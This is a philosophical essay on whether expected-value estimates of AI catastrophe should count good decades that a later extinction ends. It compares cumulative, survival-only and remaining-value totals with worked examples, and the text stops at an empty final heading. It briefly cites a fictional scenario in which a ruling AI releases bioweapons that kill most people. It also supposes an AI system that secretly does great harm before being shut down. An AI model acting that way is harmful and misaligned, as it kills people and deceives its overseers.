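# How expected-value estimates of AI catastrophe should count realised value that is later destroyed

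## What is realised, what is destroyed and what an expected value adds up

An expected-value estimate puts a single number on an uncertain prospect. The estimator lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a value, multiplies the two and adds up the products, so a 60% chance of something worth 100 and a 40% chance of something worth nothing come to 60. Philosophers and economists apply such estimates to existential catastrophes, which destroy most of the value or potential of humanity's future. For advanced AI, they ask how much it is worth giving up to make such a catastrophe less likely. Public argument about AI risk is mostly about the probabilities, and the values get less attention. It is hard to decide what value to give a history in which AI greatly benefits people for a long time and then kills everybody.

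Some writers on AI describe futures in which value is realised and later destroyed. In the last part of AI 2027, a fictional scenario of the coming years, superintelligent systems begin transforming the economy in 2028. By late 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people who have lost their jobs live on a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 the system in charge releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours.

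The good period there lasts a couple of years. The economist Charles Jones works with decades, and finds that under some assumptions the consumption gains from AI can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. According to a summary of a talk of his by Markus Academy (2023), the simplest version of his model has society run the AI for 40 years while consumption grows 55-fold. That implies growth of about 10% a year and, if the risk is constant, a chance of extinction of about 1% a year. If extinction came in year 30, people would by then be about twenty times richer than at the start. SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an account of the work from Jones's own university, reports that if the risk doubles, the best choice in the same model is never to run the AI.

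Those thirty rich years might keep their full value after the catastrophe, lose it, or change the value of everything else. Anyone making an estimate has to assume one of these, and most do so without saying which.

### What a catastrophe can destroy

If a catastrophe happened fifty years from now, after a long period of AI-driven prosperity, it could kill everyone then alive and ruin what they had built, or leave it with nobody to use it, including institutions, libraries and saved resources. It would also prevent whatever would have come next. Some people would add that it would spoil the fifty years themselves, because they would have led nowhere. "Destroyed value" can refer to any of these losses, and each affects an expected-value sum quite differently.

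Economists distinguish between a flow, which is an amount per year, like a salary, and a stock, which is an amount at a moment, like a bank balance. For humanity, the flow is the value people enjoy during a period, such as a year of happy lives. The stock is what exists at a moment and can be lost, such as people, institutions, artworks and savings. Realised value is the flow that has already occurred by a given date. A thief who empties a bank account cannot take away the dinners its owner enjoyed last year. Philosophers disagree about whether a later event can lower the worth of those dinners, and facts about the theft cannot settle that question.

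Adding stocks to an estimate of future flows can count the same good twice. On many accounts, a painting matters because people will look at it, so an estimate that includes the years of looking already includes the painting's value. The same applies to living people. When a woman with forty years ahead of her dies, she loses forty years of future flow, and an estimate that covers those years already counts that loss. One can instead hold that paintings or species are valuable in their own right, whether or not anyone is looking. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how to include this kind of value. If the value of a species or a work of art is proportional to how long it lasts, its continued existence is another flow, and rescuing it raises the value of every later year. Only a view that gives existing things extra weight, beyond the flow they would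 yield, needs a separate entry for stock.

The distinction also clarifies an odd detail in the AI 2027 ending, where the robots scan their victims' brains and keep the copies in memory, along with the genomes of animals and plants. In a sense, some of the stock survives, but the flow of human wellbeing has stopped unless somebody revives the copies.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that most of the loss from human extinction would be spread across the whole period that humanity would otherwise have had. She contrasts extinction with the Boxing Day tsunami, which we call a catastrophe partly because of the deaths that were part of it. The deaths in a human extinction would also be very bad by any ordinary standard, but the loss of the future is usually far greater than all the other losses.

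### How value adds up over time

Putting numbers on any of this requires a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Because possible futures differ in how many people live in them, the theory has to include a population axiology, a ranking of outcomes that can differ in both the number of people and their wellbeing. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. This readily supports the claim that premature extinction is enormously bad, since extinction removes nearly all the terms from the sum. Greaves points out that the claim is less obvious on a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only, or mainly, because they are better or worse for particular people.

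Ord draws the sum as a curve. Let v(t) be the value of humanity at time t, in units of value per year, with t = 0 the present and τ the date at which humanity ends. The value of the future is then the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

This equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. The construction works for a fairly wide range of theories of value, but it requires value to be at least roughly quantitative so that it can be added. Value must also be time-separable, meaning that one can determine each period's value without regard to other periods and then add the results.

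The total view is time-separable. So is a version of the average view that takes the average wellbeing of the people alive at each time and adds up those averages over the years. A version that averages the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives is not time-separable, because what one generation contributes depends on the wellbeing of all the others, including later ones. A generation whose wellbeing is 6 raises the average if everyone else in history is at 5, and lowers it if everyone else is at 7.

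If a theory is time-separable, the value it assigns to a period doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, so a later catastrophe cannot change the value of the good decades. Anyone who thinks that extinction makes those decades worth less has to reject time-separability, at least for this case.

Ord applies no pure time preference, meaning he doesn't discount a benefit merely because it comes later, so a happy year counts the same whenever it occurs. The expected sum may also be undefined. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the future's value that has no defined average, because outcomes don't become improbable fast enough as they get more extreme. Using a short list of finite histories avoids this problem, but only by assumption.

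### Three histories and two totals

Suppose that humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research group Rethink Priorities, sets this unit at one year of the world in 2023, with roughly 8 billion people each enjoying 0.85 of a year in full health. Suppose also that advanced AI, while it goes well, raises the flow to 10 units a year, and that history can continue in only three ways.

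In the first history, early loss, humanity goes extinct now and produces no more value. This has a probability of 10%. In late loss, which has a probability of 30%, humanity produces 10 units of value a year for 50 years, or 500 units, and then goes extinct. In survival, which has a probability of 60%, it produces 10 units a year for 10,000 years, or 100,000 units. These numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts.

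| History | Probability | Value from today | Cumulative count | Survival-only count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late loss | 30% | 500 | 150 | 0 |
| Survival | 60% | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Expected value | | | 60,150 | 60,000 |

The cumulative count adds up all value from the reference date, here today, to the end of a history, whether or not it ends in catastrophe. The survival-only count multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of a surviving future, so any history ending in catastrophe scores zero. Neither name is standard. The cumulative total is larger by the 150 units that come from late loss, which are 0.25% of that total.

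Muñoz Morán's model is a cumulative count built year by year. In each period the world ends with some probability r, and nothing is added from then on. Otherwise it gets through the period, and the value v of that period joins what the world has accrued already:

E = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

Adding up the value by period gives the same answer for the three histories. Humanity has a 90% chance of getting the first fifty years, which are worth 500 units, and a 60% chance of getting the remaining 9,950 years, which are worth 99,500. The expected values are 450 and 59,700, which again total 60,150. Of the 450 units expected from the first fifty years, 150 come from the histories in which catastrophe follows them and 300 from the histories in which it does not. The survival-only count includes only the 300, because it values the same fifty years at 500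 units if humanity survives afterwards and at nothing if catastrophe follows.

The gap is this small only because survival lasts 10,000 years in the example. If survival lasted 200 years, it would be worth 2,000 units, the cumulative count would be 1,350, the survival-only count would be 1,200, and late loss would supply 11% of the total. With these probabilities and 10 units a year throughout, late loss supplies a share of 25/(25 + T), where T is the length of survival in years. This share falls below 1% only when survival lasts more than about 2,500 years. A pure time preference would have much the same effect as a shorter future. Discounting by 1% a year would raise the late-loss share in the original example to about 16%.

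Estimates are mostly used to compare actions, and the gap between the two counts can be wider in those comparisons than in the totals. In the 10,000-year version, a safety measure that moves one percentage point of probability from late loss to survival is worth 995 units on the cumulative count and 1,000 on the survival-only count, a negligible difference. In the 200-year version the same measure is worth 15 and 20 units, so the survival-only count overstates its value by a third. A measure that only delays loss, moving one percentage point from early loss to late loss, is worth 5 units on the cumulative count and nothing on the survival-only count, however long survival lasts.

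### Where the survival-only count comes from

The survival-only count would be hard to defend on the total view as a rule about value, but it makes more sense as shorthand. People who discuss AI risk often give a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI leads to catastrophe, and may then simply multiply the remaining probability by the value of a good future. But p(doom) doesn't specify when the catastrophe happens. In the example it is 40%, and it would still be 40% if early loss had a probability of 30% and late loss 10%, even though the expected value would be 100 units lower.

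Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does survive. In the essay's illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the value of the best feasible future, so the product is 8%. William MacAskill says in a comment under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that his case for working on Flourishing gets weaker the higher one's p(doom) is.

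Forethought splits an action's expected value into a near-term part, up to 2100, and a future part. It sets the near-term part aside because of longtermism, here the view that the best action must be close to best for the long run. The essay scores extinction at zero. It also scores futures that survive this century but end in a later one at approximately zero, because almost all expected value lies further off. A world under misaligned AI may well contain something of value, so the essay counts a future as "near-zero" if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%.

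The 500 units of late loss fall in the part that Forethought sets aside at the outset, because fifty years from now is still before 2100. Forethought leaves those years out on the empirical assumption that their value is small compared with the value after 2100. The derivation does not require them to be worthless.

Ord makes a similar assumption when he compares existential risk with other influences on the long run. He models a near-term catastrophe as if it happened at once, and approximates the value of what follows as zero. He considers the timing fairly accurate so long as "our time" is under one percent of humanity's future. Fifty years is half a percent of the 10,000 years in the original example, which meets that condition, but a quarter of the 200 years in the other version, where the approximation fails badly. Zero is sometimes the exact value, as in the simplest model in *Optimal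 Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), where the catastrophe kills everyone immediately on launch and there are no good years before it to leave out.

### What changes when the evaluator's date moves

An estimate can also count only the value still to come at the time of evaluation, which makes it a remaining-value count. Such an estimate could use Greaves's measure of the value of humanity's future, which is what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. She needs this quantity to define existential catastrophe, and does not claim that the past is worthless.

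Today the remaining-value count and the cumulative count are both 60,150, because the evaluator's date is the same as the reference date and all 500 units of late loss are still in the future.

At the end of year 50, just before the evaluator learns which history she is in, early loss has not happened, so late loss has a probability of one third and survival two thirds. Nothing remains if the catastrophe comes, and 9,950 years worth 99,500 units remain if it does not. The remaining-value count is two thirds of 99,500, or about 66,333. The cumulative count, which still uses the old reference date, is one third of 500 plus two thirds of 100,000, or about 66,833.

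The difference is exactly 500, the value of the fifty years already lived. Both histories that are still possible include those years, so on a time-separable theory nothing she chooses in year 50 can change the difference, and the two counts rank her options in the same order. But they value the history itself differently. If the catastrophe then comes, that history is worth 500 units on the cumulative count, as it would have been from the start, and zero on the remaining-value count.

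## The view that a good period keeps its full worth after it ends

One view is that the catastrophe does not reduce the value of the good decades before it. A happy century is worth the same whether or not another follows it. If late loss happens, the 500 units that people enjoyed over those fifty years stay in the total. The extinction in year 50 is still terrible, but all of its harm comes from the deaths it involves and the 9,950 good years it prevents.

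### Ord's curve and the theories that fit it

Ord's integral gives the view an exact form. Split the area under v(t) at year 50:

∫₀^τ v(t) dt = ∫₀^50 v(t) dt + ∫₅₀^τ v(t) dt

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the years after 50, so a catastrophe in year 50 reduces the second term to zero but leaves the first at 500. The total also equals v̄τ, where v̄ is the average value per year, so a future a thousand times as long with the same average is a thousand times as good.

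Splitting the total like this requires both of Ord's conditions, that value can be added and that it is time-separable. Adding value takes more than ranking histories from best to worst. Ord assumes that value has a true zero, like length and unlike temperature in Celsius. If the zero were arbitrary, subtracting 10 from every year's value would make late loss and survival equally worthless.

Many theories of value are time-separable. The height of the curve can represent happiness minus suffering, but it can also include art, knowledge, achievements or the environment, and a penalty for inequality among people alive at the same time. Ord allows the total view, the period-by-period average, some person-affecting views, and critical-level views, on which an extra life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some fixed level. He also allows theories on which each additional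 person living at a given time adds less value than the one before. He excludes the average over everyone who ever lives and any theory on which additional people add less and less value over the whole of history.

The two theories with diminishing value treat a lost future very differently. Suppose value is the square root of the number of people, and there are two successive generations of 100 people. If we take the square root of each generation's population separately, each generation is worth 10 and the history is worth 20. Had the second generation never lived, the first would still be worth 10. If we instead take the square root of the total population, the 200 people are worth about 14.1, and there is no answer to how much of that came from the first generation. A penalty for inequality between centuries would cause the same problem, because the worth of a rich century would depend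 on how poor the next one was.

The value of an achievement is harder to assign to a particular time. Suppose astronomers begin a survey of the sky in year 40 and would finish it in year 60. If the value lies in the finished survey, a defender of the view can place it in year 60, so the catastrophe in year 50 prevents that value from being realised but doesn't destroy any realised value. Someone who thinks the catastrophe makes the ten years of observing worthless in retrospect has rejected time-separability. Both descriptions fit the facts, so choosing between them requires an argument.

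### Why a later ending should leave earlier years alone

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that a mere difference in date is no reason to care more about one moment's experience than another's. This view, called temporal neutrality, underlies the rejection of pure time preference. Ord cites in support the economists Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod, and experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when someone else would receive a benefit or bear a cost. People do often prefer their own pleasures to be in the future, however. If dates don't matter in themselves, a good year does not lose value just because it is past.

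Neutrality further supports the view if it covers the order of events as well as their dates. The universe contained no people for billions of years before us, and hardly anyone thinks this makes today's happiness worth less. If order makes no difference, an empty universe after us can't make it worth less either. A critic may reply that order does matter, and that a good century followed by nothing is worse than one preceded by nothing. Sidgwick's principle does not refute her, because she can be neutral about dates and still think that the value of one period depends on its relation to others.

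She has more trouble with the fact that every history ends. Mark Johnston, discussing Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, writes that the lights will eventually go out and that "the issue is just how brightly they will burn in the interim." In the running example, even survival ends after 10,000 years. If an ending wipes out the value of everything before it, survival is also worth zero, so the whole expected value is zero and no safety measure is worth anything.

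The critic's rule gives strange results even if she applies it only to catastrophic endings. If a catastrophe kills everyone in what would have been humanity's last year anyway, nearly 100,000 units vanish because of an event that shortens history by less than a year. The rule also undercounts when risk never goes away. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through all 10,000 years is about 0.0045%, so the survival-only count is about 4.5 units. That is less than half of one good year, although humanity can expect about a thousand good years, worth 9,990 units. The critic could avoid the absurdity by softening the rule, so that an ending takes away only part of the earlier value, and a smaller part the longer history has lasted. The fact that all histories end therefore counts against scoring them at zero, but not against every view on which endings matter.

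People drawn to assigning zero value to good things that are later destroyed often feel that effort is pointless if everything we make will decay. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, replies that "pointless" can mean having no goal or having a goal one cannot reach, and that neither describes most of what people do. They can graduate, marry and travel whether or not humanity lasts. They can't influence readers for thousands of years if there will be no readers, an ambition he compares to trying to jump to the moon. Time with family and friends has little to do with goals.

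In late loss, the cures work and people enjoy their extra years of health. A researcher who spends year 49 on a project that would have produced benefits in year 70 has wasted her effort, but the estimate never counted those benefits in year 49, because they belong to year 70. Trisel doubts that there are objective standards of significance. He argues that nobody has to adopt a standard that makes significance depend on a long future, though someone who cares about posterity above everything else may still adopt one.

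Seneca, the Roman Stoic, wrote in *On the Shortness of Life* that the past is the part of our lives over which fortune has lost its power. In one of his letters he adds that what we have can be taken from us, but never the fact that we had it. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived Nazi concentration camps, similarly argues in *Man's Search for Meaning* that only possibilities are transitory, and that once they are made real they are safe in the past. He regards having been as a way of being, perhaps the most secure one.

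Defenders of this view are right that no catastrophe in year 50 can make it false that people were happy in year 20. But this fact supports a conclusion about value only if the goodness of year 20 depends on nothing outside that year. A critic can agree that the past is fixed and say that one fixed fact about year 20 is that nothing lasting came of it. Frankl's remark that having been is a way of being is also open to question, because many people think past things do not exist at all.

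### Does past happiness have to exist?

Presentists hold that only present things and events exist. Eternalists hold that past, present and future are equally real, much as distant places are as real as nearby ones. On an intermediate view, the past and present are real but the future is not. If presentism is true, the fifty happy years do not exist after the catastrophe, and one may wonder how they can then contribute to a total.

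Francesco Orilia has discussed this mainly in terms of pain. In *The Moral Desirability of Presentism* (2018), he starts from Arthur Prior's discussion of the relief people express when they say "Thank goodness that's over." He argues that it would be morally better if presentism were true, because the absence of pain is better than its presence and the past contained dreadful pain, above all in the Holocaust. Eternalism implies that this suffering is part of reality, as suffering on a distant planet would be, whereas presentism implies that it was part of reality but no longer is.

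A parallel argument favours eternalism, because the presence of joy is better than its absence and eternalism keeps past joyful events in reality. Orilia acknowledges this argument but thinks that his own outweighs it. He imagines a demon tossing a coin. If it lands on one side, the demon does nothing. If it lands on the other, he gives several people extraordinary pleasure and one person excruciating pain. Orilia thinks that most of us would hope the demon does nothing, and should prefer the erasure of past pain even if past joy goes with it. He adds that people who didn't know whose life they would have would refuse to make the past part of reality, for fear of getting one of the terrible lives. Both cases concern joy that comes together with agony, so they give no reason to think that past joy considered alone counts for nothing.

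A referee put to Orilia a case much like late loss, in which the universe ends in a "Big Crunch" along with all sentient life. If presentism were true, there would then be nothing at all, whereas an eternalist could take some comfort in the earlier times when there was life. Orilia doubts that this settles the matter, but he is willing to make his conclusion conditional on there being no Big Crunch. He returns to the subject in a dialogue in *Is Presentism Morally More Desirable than Eternalism?* (Orilia 2025), where the presentist says that if the past had contained no suffering, we should perhaps prefer eternalism. By that reasoning, if fifty years of health and plenty ended in extinction, they would be a good reason to hope that eternalism is true, at least for someone who ignored the earlier centuries.

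All of this assumes that the value of a world depends mainly on what exists in it, which is awkward for anyone estimating the value of the future. A presentist denies that future events exist, just as she denies that past ones do, so at the start of survival none of its 10,000 good years exist except the present moment. If a year had to exist in order to count, she could count only that moment. A presentist who worries about AI risk already counts years that don't exist because they will happen, so she needs a reason other than nonexistence for leaving out years that did happen.

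Graziani (2021), in *Presentism and the pain of the past*, rejects the assumption. He argues that a world's value depends on its history, so two worlds with the same history are equally good or bad whichever theory of time is true of them. To test this, he compares an eternalist world that has our actual history with a presentist world that has extra suffering in its history, and asks how much extra suffering it would take to make the eternalist world the better one. If the existence of past pain matters, some amount of extra suffering must balance it. Graziani's own intuition is that any extra suffering would make the presentist world worse, in which case the existence of the past doesn't matter. Someone else might require three more months of the Second World War and the camps. That is a horrifying amount of suffering, but it's tiny compared with all the pain of the past, so the existence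 of the past would still matter very little.

Graziani then compares two events in a presentist world, a past torture and a toe that somebody is stubbing now. Only the stubbed toe exists, yet almost everyone will think that the torture matters more to how good that world is. If a past pain and a present pain are equally bad, the present one may seem to matter more. Graziani attributes this to our being more involved in present events. That involvement makes sense because we can act only on what comes later, but it doesn't measure how much an event matters to the value of a world.

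His test also works for happiness. It compares late loss in an eternalist world with late loss in a presentist world where everybody gets one extra good day before the end. If the presentist history seems better, the past's existence adds no value beyond that of its having happened.

The presentist in Orilia's dialogue answers that we should compare the two theories of time by assuming the same history under each. On that comparison, the presentist says, the more suffering the past contained, the more we should hope that presentism is true. Even if this is correct, it has little effect on an expected-value estimate, because the estimator compares different histories and the same theory of time is true of all of them. It would matter only if a good year counted for less once it was past. Orilia does think that past events count for less than present ones in a presentist world, but he also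 thinks that a world with the Holocaust in its past is far worse than one without it. He gives the past some weight, so the 500 units would not drop to zero on his view either.

The value claim requires that statements about the past can be true. Presentists have to explain what makes it true now that people were happy, since the happy people are gone. Some say that the universe now has the property of having contained them. Orilia proposes that past people still exist in a form that is no longer concrete, and have properties such as having been happy. He compares whatever makes such statements true to a film, because a film of a torture doesn't contain the victim's pain. A film of a happy century wouldn't contain any happiness either, but the value claim would need it only to make it true that the happiness occurred. The eternalist in the 2025 dialogue, drawing on the philosopher L. Nathan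 Oaklander, objects that only the past event itself can make such a statement true. The presentist replies that this assumes presentism is false. If the objection succeeded, presentists would lose every truth about the past, not just those about the value of the good decades.

So the view does not need eternalism, and eternalism would not be enough to establish it. An eternalist can consistently say that year 20 and the catastrophe in year 50 are equally real, and that the catastrophe lowers the value of year 20. Eternalism also does not mean that anyone is still enjoying year 20 in year 60. Graziani suspects that some discomfort with eternalism comes from picturing past events as if they were still going on, and the comfort people take in it may have the same source.

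### Lenman on the timing of extinction

If nothing after year 50 can harm the first fifty years, one may ask why it matters whether humanity continues. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no difference when humanity dies out. The late-loss and survival histories show why this can seem plausible. Both contain the same fifty good years, and extinction takes nothing away from them. Survival has many more years after that, but it ends too. Someone looking at both from outside time sees two finite stretches of human life. In late loss, the people who would have lived after year 50 never exist, so they can't miss anything.

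According to Trisel, who finds this argument convincing, Lenman thinks the timing does matter from a "generation-centered" perspective. People want successors who will appreciate what they leave behind. That gives each generation a reason to want another one after it, but the reason depends on where that generation stands in history. The catastrophe also kills everyone alive in year 50, and Lenman's impersonal claim about when humanity ends is compatible with this being terrible for them.

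His challenge is to the step from saying that a good period keeps its worth to saying that more good periods are better. The first claim is about one period, so reaching the second requires comparing histories of different lengths and holding that each extra period adds something. Ord gets this result by multiplying v̄ by τ. Someone could agree that the first fifty years keep all their worth and still rank histories by v̄ alone. That person would call late loss and survival equally good, because both average 10 units a year while they last.

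Someone who holds this view would also reject the survival-only count, because it assigns late loss a value of zero, while she values late loss as highly as survival. On the cumulative count, moving one percentage point of probability from late loss to survival is worth 995 units. For her, that shift has no impersonal value, and the case for it rests on the people the catastrophe would kill and their wish for successors.

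A defender of the total view can agree with Lenman that the date of extinction doesn't matter in itself. Suppose a population of 8 billion lasts for 50 years, or a population of 800 million lives equally well and lasts for 500 years. Each history contains 400 billion years of good life. On the total view, they are equally good, although the second ends 450 years later. A later extinction is better only if more good life comes before it, as it does in survival.

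She can then ask why the later years in survival shouldn't count. People in year 5,020 are as happy as people in year 20. If the happiness in year 20 makes the history better, temporal neutrality implies that the later date is no reason to ignore the happiness in year 5,020. Time-separability implies that the many good years already past are no reason to ignore it either. Anyone who accepts both principles and thinks that one good period improves a history has to agree that further good periods improve it too.

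A follower of Lenman can reject time-separability or deny that any good period, even the first, makes a history better. On the second option, happy lives are good for the people who live them, but a history that contains them is no better, impersonally, than one that doesn't. This is consistent, but it applies to the first fifty years as much as to the rest, so the 500 units in late loss have no impersonal value. Early loss is then worse than late loss only because of how it affects people who are already alive, including by frustrating their wish for successors.

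Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, gives the total view some support. He argues that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. Other philosophers appeal to something further, such as the value of humanity itself, but he argues that this will sometimes conflict with the welfare of future lives in ways they can't plausibly resolve. Because his argument is about where the reasons come from, it is less useful against someone who doubts that future welfare gives us an impersonal reason at all.

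A preference for early extinction can also be coherent and need not be misanthropic, as Stoner (2024) argues in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*. The total view is consistent with this. If suffering outweighed happiness in every future year, v(t) would be negative and each further year would lower the total.

The hardest objections concern futures in which v(t) is positive. In a paper on the badness of extinction presented by Queen's University, Owen Clifton describes the total view, which sums happiness, as the dominant one and raises two problems for it. First, many people think that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create happy people. If they are right, the total view gives the wrong explanation of why the years after year 50 matter, since almost everyone who would live in them has not been born yet. Second, a dystopia can contain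 more net happiness than a utopia. Suppose that survival is the utopia, with 10 units a year for 10,000 years, and that a dystopia yields 1 unit a year for 200,000 years. The dystopia totals 200,000 units and survival 100,000, so on the total view losing the dystopia would be twice as bad. If both lasted equally long, the utopia would be ten times better on the total view, but many people would choose the utopia even if it were shorter.

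## The view that only the value still to come should be counted

A government deciding at the end of year 50 whether to shut down an AI system can't change the fifty good years that came before. Estimates are for choosing between options, and those years are the same under every option. So someone can agree that the good years keep their full worth and still leave them out of the estimate.

### Why the past cancels

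Let P be the value realised before the decision, and let Rᵢ be the value still to come in history i. On a time-separable theory, the whole history is worth P + Rᵢ. If option a gives history i the probability pᵢ(a), the expected value of a is

E(a) = Σ pᵢ(a)(P + Rᵢ) = P + Σ pᵢ(a)Rᵢ

because the probabilities add up to 1. The expected value of option b also starts with P, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

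E(a) − E(b) = Σ pᵢ(a)Rᵢ − Σ pᵢ(b)Rᵢ

In the running example, suppose a safety measure at the end of year 50 would raise the probability of survival from two thirds to three quarters. The remaining-value count values the measure at a twelfth of 99,500 units, or about 8,292. The cumulative count gives the same gain, since the expected total rises from about 66,833 to 75,125. The survival-only count gives about 8,333, which is too high because it includes a twelfth of the 500 units already lived, which the measure cannot affect.

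Leaving out P also means the evaluator doesn't have to weigh the happiness of past centuries against their famines and slavery, which she may not know how to do. Her options rank in the same order whether P is 500, five million or minus five million, so people who disagree about the past can use the same estimate.

Formal models of rational choice often count only the value still to come. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, a 2011 paper on rational agents, an agent at time k adds up discounted rewards from k onwards. Such an agent changes its plans when the relative weights of future dates change, not because it drops past rewards. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) makes this point for streams of consumption that start at a later date. If the decision-maker discounts at a constant rate, she will still rank the streams in the same order when that date arrives, but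 if the rate is not constant, her ranking may change.

Suppose an evaluator can have 10 units in year 50 or 12 in year 51, and she divides any benefit by one plus the number of years until it arrives. Today she prefers the later benefit, at about 0.23 against 0.20, but in year 50 she will prefer the earlier one, at 10 against 6. An evaluator with no pure time preference discounts at a constant rate of zero, so she prefers the 12 units on both dates.

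P cancels whatever its value, so the cancellation is no evidence that the past was worth nothing. Similarly, a driver halfway to Rome has already driven many kilometres, but she can choose between two roads without knowing how many, because the number is the same whichever road she takes.

The argument also works only for value that is already past when somebody decides. Today all 500 units of late loss are still ahead, and today's choices affect whether anyone will enjoy them. An estimator who scores late loss at zero now, because everything in it will be over by year 51, applies the argument fifty years too early. The algebra also requires value to be separable across time, so P does not drop out if value is measured as an average over everyone who ever lives.

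### How definitions of existential catastrophe leave out the past

The best-known definitions of existential catastrophe concern only the future. On Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, such a catastrophe either ends intelligent life from Earth too early or permanently wipes out most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which means getting locked into a bad set of futures that might contain no people, no civilisation, or a civilisation with little or no value.

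Fifty good years that have already happened are not part of anyone's potential, so on these definitions they neither add to the catastrophe nor make up for it. Ord can still think the past matters, and his chapter *Existential risk* (2020) treats the betrayal of our past as a concern alongside the destruction of our potential.

It is hard to say whether humanity has lost its "potential" when some hope remains. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If this counts as a permanent loss of potential, it would be odd for humanity to recover later. If it doesn't count, the definition omits the kind of event that people want to avoid. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose instead defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large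 fraction of expected value, where value is whatever we care about.

By their definition, humanity suffers two existential catastrophes if the regime takes over and the chance of escape later disappears. Suppose the future had an expected value of 1,000 units before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1%. The takeover destroys 990 units. Losing the chance of escape destroys the other 10, which is all the value that remained but only 1% of the original value.

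Greaves also thinks that "potential" should mean expected value. She argues against defining it as the value of the best future still possible, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. Under that definition, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not reduce humanity's potential either, but she thinks it should count as an existential catastrophe.

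Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. She rejects this definition because many of the feared scenarios, such as a locked-in dictatorship, are catastrophes precisely because humanity would not follow that course. Ordinary expected value has neither problem, and she finds that using the term directly is less confusing.

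Her more exact version compares three expected values. E(V) is the expected value given the evaluator's evidence, E(V; C) is what it would be if event C happened, and E(V; X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V; C) > α × [E(V) − E(V; X)]

The bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks some vagueness here is good because the concept itself is vague.

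If V is the value of the whole of history, it includes P. But P appears in all three expected values, and both sides of the inequality are differences, so P cancels and doesn't have to be excluded. For the same reason, the inequality doesn't need a true zero for value, whereas Ord's comparison of short and long futures does.

Greaves also has to define "if event C happened". She imagines that AI technology has permanently locked in a dictatorship, but only the inner circle knows. If everyone else later discovers this, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, even though the discovery has not made the future worse. She therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which moves probability to what would follow if the event occurred and ignores what the event would reveal about its causes.

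When the evaluator is unsure how good the past was, whether P cancels depends on the same choice. Suppose a government would probably shut down an AI system only after finding that it had secretly done great harm. A shutdown would then be evidence of a worse past. An evaluator who calculated expected value conditional on a shutdown would count that harm against shutting down, though the shutdown didn't cause it. With imaging, the expected value of the past is the same under both options, so P cancels.

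Past losses disappear from the inequality along with past gains. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since, 2023 estimates already include its effects, so assuming that it happened does not change them. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". One answer she considers is that the takeover was an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had beforehand, even if not relative to the evidence of 2023.

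### The reference-date problem

Including P doesn't change differences in expected value, but it does change the fraction of value lost. Suppose humanity would certainly have 10,000 equally good years without a catastrophe, but one ends it after 9,500. The catastrophe destroys 5% of the future measured from the start, and all of it measured from just before the catastrophe. Measured from any year s between those points, the fraction lost is 500/(10,000 − s), which passes 50% after year 9,000 and 90% after about year 9,444. If each year is worth 10 units, the loss is 5,000 units from whichever of these dates it is measured.

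So whether this extinction counts as an existential catastrophe depends on when one asks. Greaves accepts this, since her inequality is relative to a time and an evaluator. But the definition gives strange results late in history. If humanity had only one afternoon left, an event that ended humanity at lunchtime would pass any threshold, because it would destroy all the remaining expected value, even though humanity would lose only an afternoon.

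In the running example, an extinction at the end of year 50 would leave humanity with 500 of the 60,150 units it can expect today, a loss of about 99%, so the date makes little difference. If survival would otherwise last only 200 years, humanity can expect 1,350 units today, and the same extinction would destroy 850 of them, or 63%. It would be an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Judged on the eve of the extinction, it would pass both thresholds.

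The remaining-value count is also a poor record of how well history is going. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 0.1% a year, with no fixed end date. At 10 units a year, the expected value of the future is about 10,000 units. If humanity survives fifty years, it has realised 500 units and can still expect about 10,000 more. The cumulative count has risen to about 10,500, while the remaining-value count has not changed. The remaining-value count is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on safety in year 50, but it leaves out the value realised since the start.

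An estimator who reports a loss as a percentage should therefore state the date from which she measures it. For a decision made now, the natural date is today, because today's options can affect everything from now on. A loss reported in absolute units doesn't depend on that date, provided that the theory of value is time-separable.

### A brief horror and a brief golden age

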